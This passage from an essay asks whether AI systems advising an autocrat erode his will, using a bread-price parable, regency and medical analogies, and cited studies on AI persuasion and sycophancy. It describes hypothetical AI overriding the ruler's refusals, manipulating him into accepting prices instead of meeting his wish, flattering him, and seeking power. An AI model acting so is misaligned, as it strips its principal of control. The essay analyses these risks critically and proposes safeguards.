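Being faithful to the ruler's present wish seems a sensible middle course, but engineers could get the design wrong. Suppose they built the apparatus to make the country match his wishes as closely as possible at every moment. It could then succeed by persuading him that 12 coins is a reasonable price, which may be much easier than changing the price of bread. This would be a design mistake, because his wish today is for cheap bread, not for contentment with whatever bread costs. An apparatus that serves today's wish has no reason to talk him out of it. The ruler would find it hard to tell the two designs apart, since both leave him content.

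### Regents and patients

Serving the wish a ruler would have if he were fully informed should produce the best results, because it corrects for everything he doesn't know. But a guardian treats a ward the same way. Louis XIV became king of France at the age of four, and his mother, Anne of Austria, governed as regent in his name. Even if she had wanted only what he would want as a grown man, and had judged it perfectly, the child would not have been governing France.

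A regency ends when the king comes of age, as Louis did at thirteen. A ruler's regency under AI systems would end only once he understood his country as well as they do, which will never happen if they keep improving.

A closer parallel is the *substituted judgment* standard in medicine, which requires whoever decides on treatment for an unconscious patient to choose what she would have chosen, even if they think another choice would be better for her. They rely on what she said and did while she could decide. The standard applies only because she can't decide now. A patient who can decide may refuse a good treatment for a bad reason, and her doctors must normally accept her refusal.

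The ruler is awake and asking for bread at 10 coins. An apparatus that charges 14, on the grounds that a fully informed ruler would want that price, treats him like an unconscious patient whose family must decide for her. It also has worse evidence than the family, who remember how she made decisions of this kind. The fully informed ruler has never existed, so there are no past decisions of his to use as evidence.

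The ruler might choose this arrangement himself, by ordering the apparatus to do what he would want if he knew what it knows. Who decides then depends on whether the apparatus obeys him when he hears about the 14 coins and says no. If it does, it is following his present wish, and its judgment of what he would want if informed serves only as advice. If it doesn't, he has made it regent for life. He could compromise by ordering the apparatus to argue its case for a week before his refusal takes effect. He would still make the final decision, but the more easily a machine can persuade people, the less control that would give him.

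### How easily people change their minds

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI and human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of their four experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether the persuader was a human or an AI system. They compared the changes in rating with those of people who had chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

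Members of the public who tried to persuade others shifted them by 4.7 points on average, and professional canvassers by 6.9. Debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition shifted people by 8.3 points, and by 9.7 after about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them. The AI systems shifted people by about 13 points, and the researchers estimated that none of the 275 human persuaders did better.

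The AI's advantage came mainly from volume. It replied within a second in about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to a debater's length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

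The researchers told these systems to persuade people by giving them information. Nobody has told the apparatus to persuade the ruler, but it also gives him information whenever he asks it a question. If true claims move people as much as false ones, making the apparatus honest would not remove the effect. He would change his mind for true reasons, which would be a large improvement, but the apparatus would still have chosen which true reasons he heard.

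Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again in September 2026, typically ten months later. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. An autocrat is in a different position because he hears from his apparatus every day. If the AI's effect fades steadily, it loses about 17% of what remains each month. If one conversation a month only restored the original shift, the ruler's opinion would stay between 10.7 and 12.9 points from where it would otherwise have been. People may lose more in the first month than later, which would make the lower figure too high, and nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations keep the effect going.

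The ruler may be easier or harder to persuade than these participants, who were paid volunteers talking to a stranger about policies they could not decide. He has more at stake and is probably more suspicious, but he has also watched the apparatus succeed for years, which may make it more persuasive than a stranger. The AI's lead over humans was smaller with people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 for those who knew less. If that holds for rulers, the apparatus will influence him more on soil and mills than on the court politics he has studied all his life.

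### When the adviser agrees with him

An adviser can also distort a ruler's will by never challenging it. AI models tend to agree with their users and flatter them, which researchers call *sycophancy*. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people who consulted a sycophantic model about a conflict with someone else rated themselves about 1.1 points more in the right on the rating scale and 0.5 points less likely to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were keener to use it again. The increase in feeling right was larger among people who already thought well of AI.

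*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied real use rather than an experiment. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, and the data came from Anthropic's product.

The researchers used AI models to classify 1.5 million of people's conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. They count a conversation as disempowering if it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, her value judgments less true to her own values, or her actions less in line with those values. Deference alone doesn't count, since a patient can defer to a good doctor and still get what she values.

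About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality. This was usually because the model endorsed what the user already believed, and less often because it invented facts. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of harm appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development. Users rated conversations with this potential more highly than average.

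These rates come from ordinary users, but they give a rough idea of what frequent use would mean for a ruler. If he consulted his AI systems 20 times a day, he would have 7,300 conversations a year. At the ordinary rate, five or six of them would have severe potential to distort his picture of reality. Governing involves many value judgments, so the rate for conversations about society and culture may be a better guide. About 5% of those are rated moderate or worse, which would be one conversation a day.

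Sharma and colleagues found signs that some users had adopted false beliefs or taken actions they regretted. They found no such signs of distorted value judgments, the harm most relevant to the ruler's will. This offers him little reassurance, because people whose values have shifted may never notice it or return to complain.

Faithful AI systems would not flatter the ruler to win favour. But training them on his approval might reward them for agreeing with him, as it might with any model that learns from its users' ratings. His will would then still be his own in the plainest sense, since he would hear little except his own views, but he would lose the chance to change his mind when the country changed.

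### Pharaoh had advisers too

Rulers have never formed their wishes alone. *The Hidden Philosopher King* (Patapan, 2025) gives the examples of Joseph, who advised Pharaoh, and the Capuchin monk who advised Cardinal Richelieu and became known as the *éminence grise*, or grey eminence. Joseph's case is especially hard to reconcile with the view that the apparatus takes away the ruler's will. In the Bible, he tells Pharaoh what his dreams mean, recommends storing grain for seven years, and then runs the grain supply himself. Few readers conclude that Pharaoh ruled Egypt in name only, even though he could not interpret his own dreams.

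The usual reply, that a ruler can compare competing human advisers but has only one apparatus, is only partly true as history. Pharaoh's magicians had failed before Joseph arrived, so Joseph had no rival, and Frederick confided in one valet. But people do suspect that a ruler with a single hidden adviser has lost some of his power, which is why calling an adviser a "grey eminence" reflects badly on the ruler. People's judgment of a ruler's power therefore already depends on how many advisers he listens to.

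Competition also helps a ruler who can't tell which adviser is right. Suppose a king's grain minister wants to close two mills and his treasurer objects. The king may understand neither argument, but he learns that the closure is open to dispute. He can ask who would gain or lose from it, and may discover that the treasurer's brother owns one of the mills. With a single AI system, he gets one recommendation and no motives to examine. He could tell it to argue both sides, but both arguments would draw on the same records and the same picture of what he cares about.

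Human advisers also reach a king late, after a nurse, a priest, a father and tutors have shaped him, and no adviser controls all of those influences. A ruler who took power before he had an apparatus has the same protection. His heir may not, if the apparatus taught him to read, chose his history books and answered his questions about the north. The comparison with Pharaoh therefore fits the heir much less well than it fits his father.

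The historian Yuval Noah Harari sees a related weakness in dictatorships. In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he points out that an AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the press. Harari's AI is trying to gain power, unlike a faithful one, but those institutions would also contradict a president whose AI had unintentionally misinformed her. An autocrat has removed the people who could have told him that his wishes rested on a mistake.

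### Several systems instead of one

The ruler could have several AI systems brief him separately. How much this helps depends on how independent their omissions are. Suppose each system leaves out one in five of the facts he would want to know. If three systems make their omissions independently, all three will miss a given fact less than one time in a hundred (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). But suppose half of each system's omissions are facts missing from the village records that all three use. Then all three will miss a given fact about ten times in a hundred, and using ten systems instead of three would hardly change that.

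So the ruler needs separate sources of information more than he needs separate AI systems. One system might use the tax records and another the reports of inspectors who visit villages in person. He also needs different suppliers. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could give one side an advantage in persuading people by deciding which positions their models will argue for. If one firm built all three systems, and none of them would ever argue for a higher price of bread, the ruler might never learn that anyone could want one.

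If the ruler replaces whichever system annoys him most, the ones that remain after ten years will be those that agree with him, even if none of them ever tried to please him. He could guard against this by keeping each system for a fixed term, whatever he thinks of it.

He could also check whether the apparatus had bent his will, without understanding any of the forty pages. Each autumn, before reading that year's briefings, he would write down what he wants for the country and why, and seal the note. In spring he would compare it with what he now wants. A change would not prove that the apparatus had bent his will, since he might have learned something. But if his wishes kept moving towards whatever was easiest to deliver, 10 coins one year and 12 the next, he would have a reason to send someone north who did not report through the apparatus.

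Independent systems would also disagree about what he would want if he knew everything. One might predict that he would choose bread at 14 coins and payments to the poor, and another that he would keep the price at 10 and buy grain abroad at any cost. Better data might settle some of these disagreements. But if the answer depended on which facts he learned first or which of his loyalties gave way, there would be no single informed wish for the systems to discover, and he would have to choose between the plans himself.
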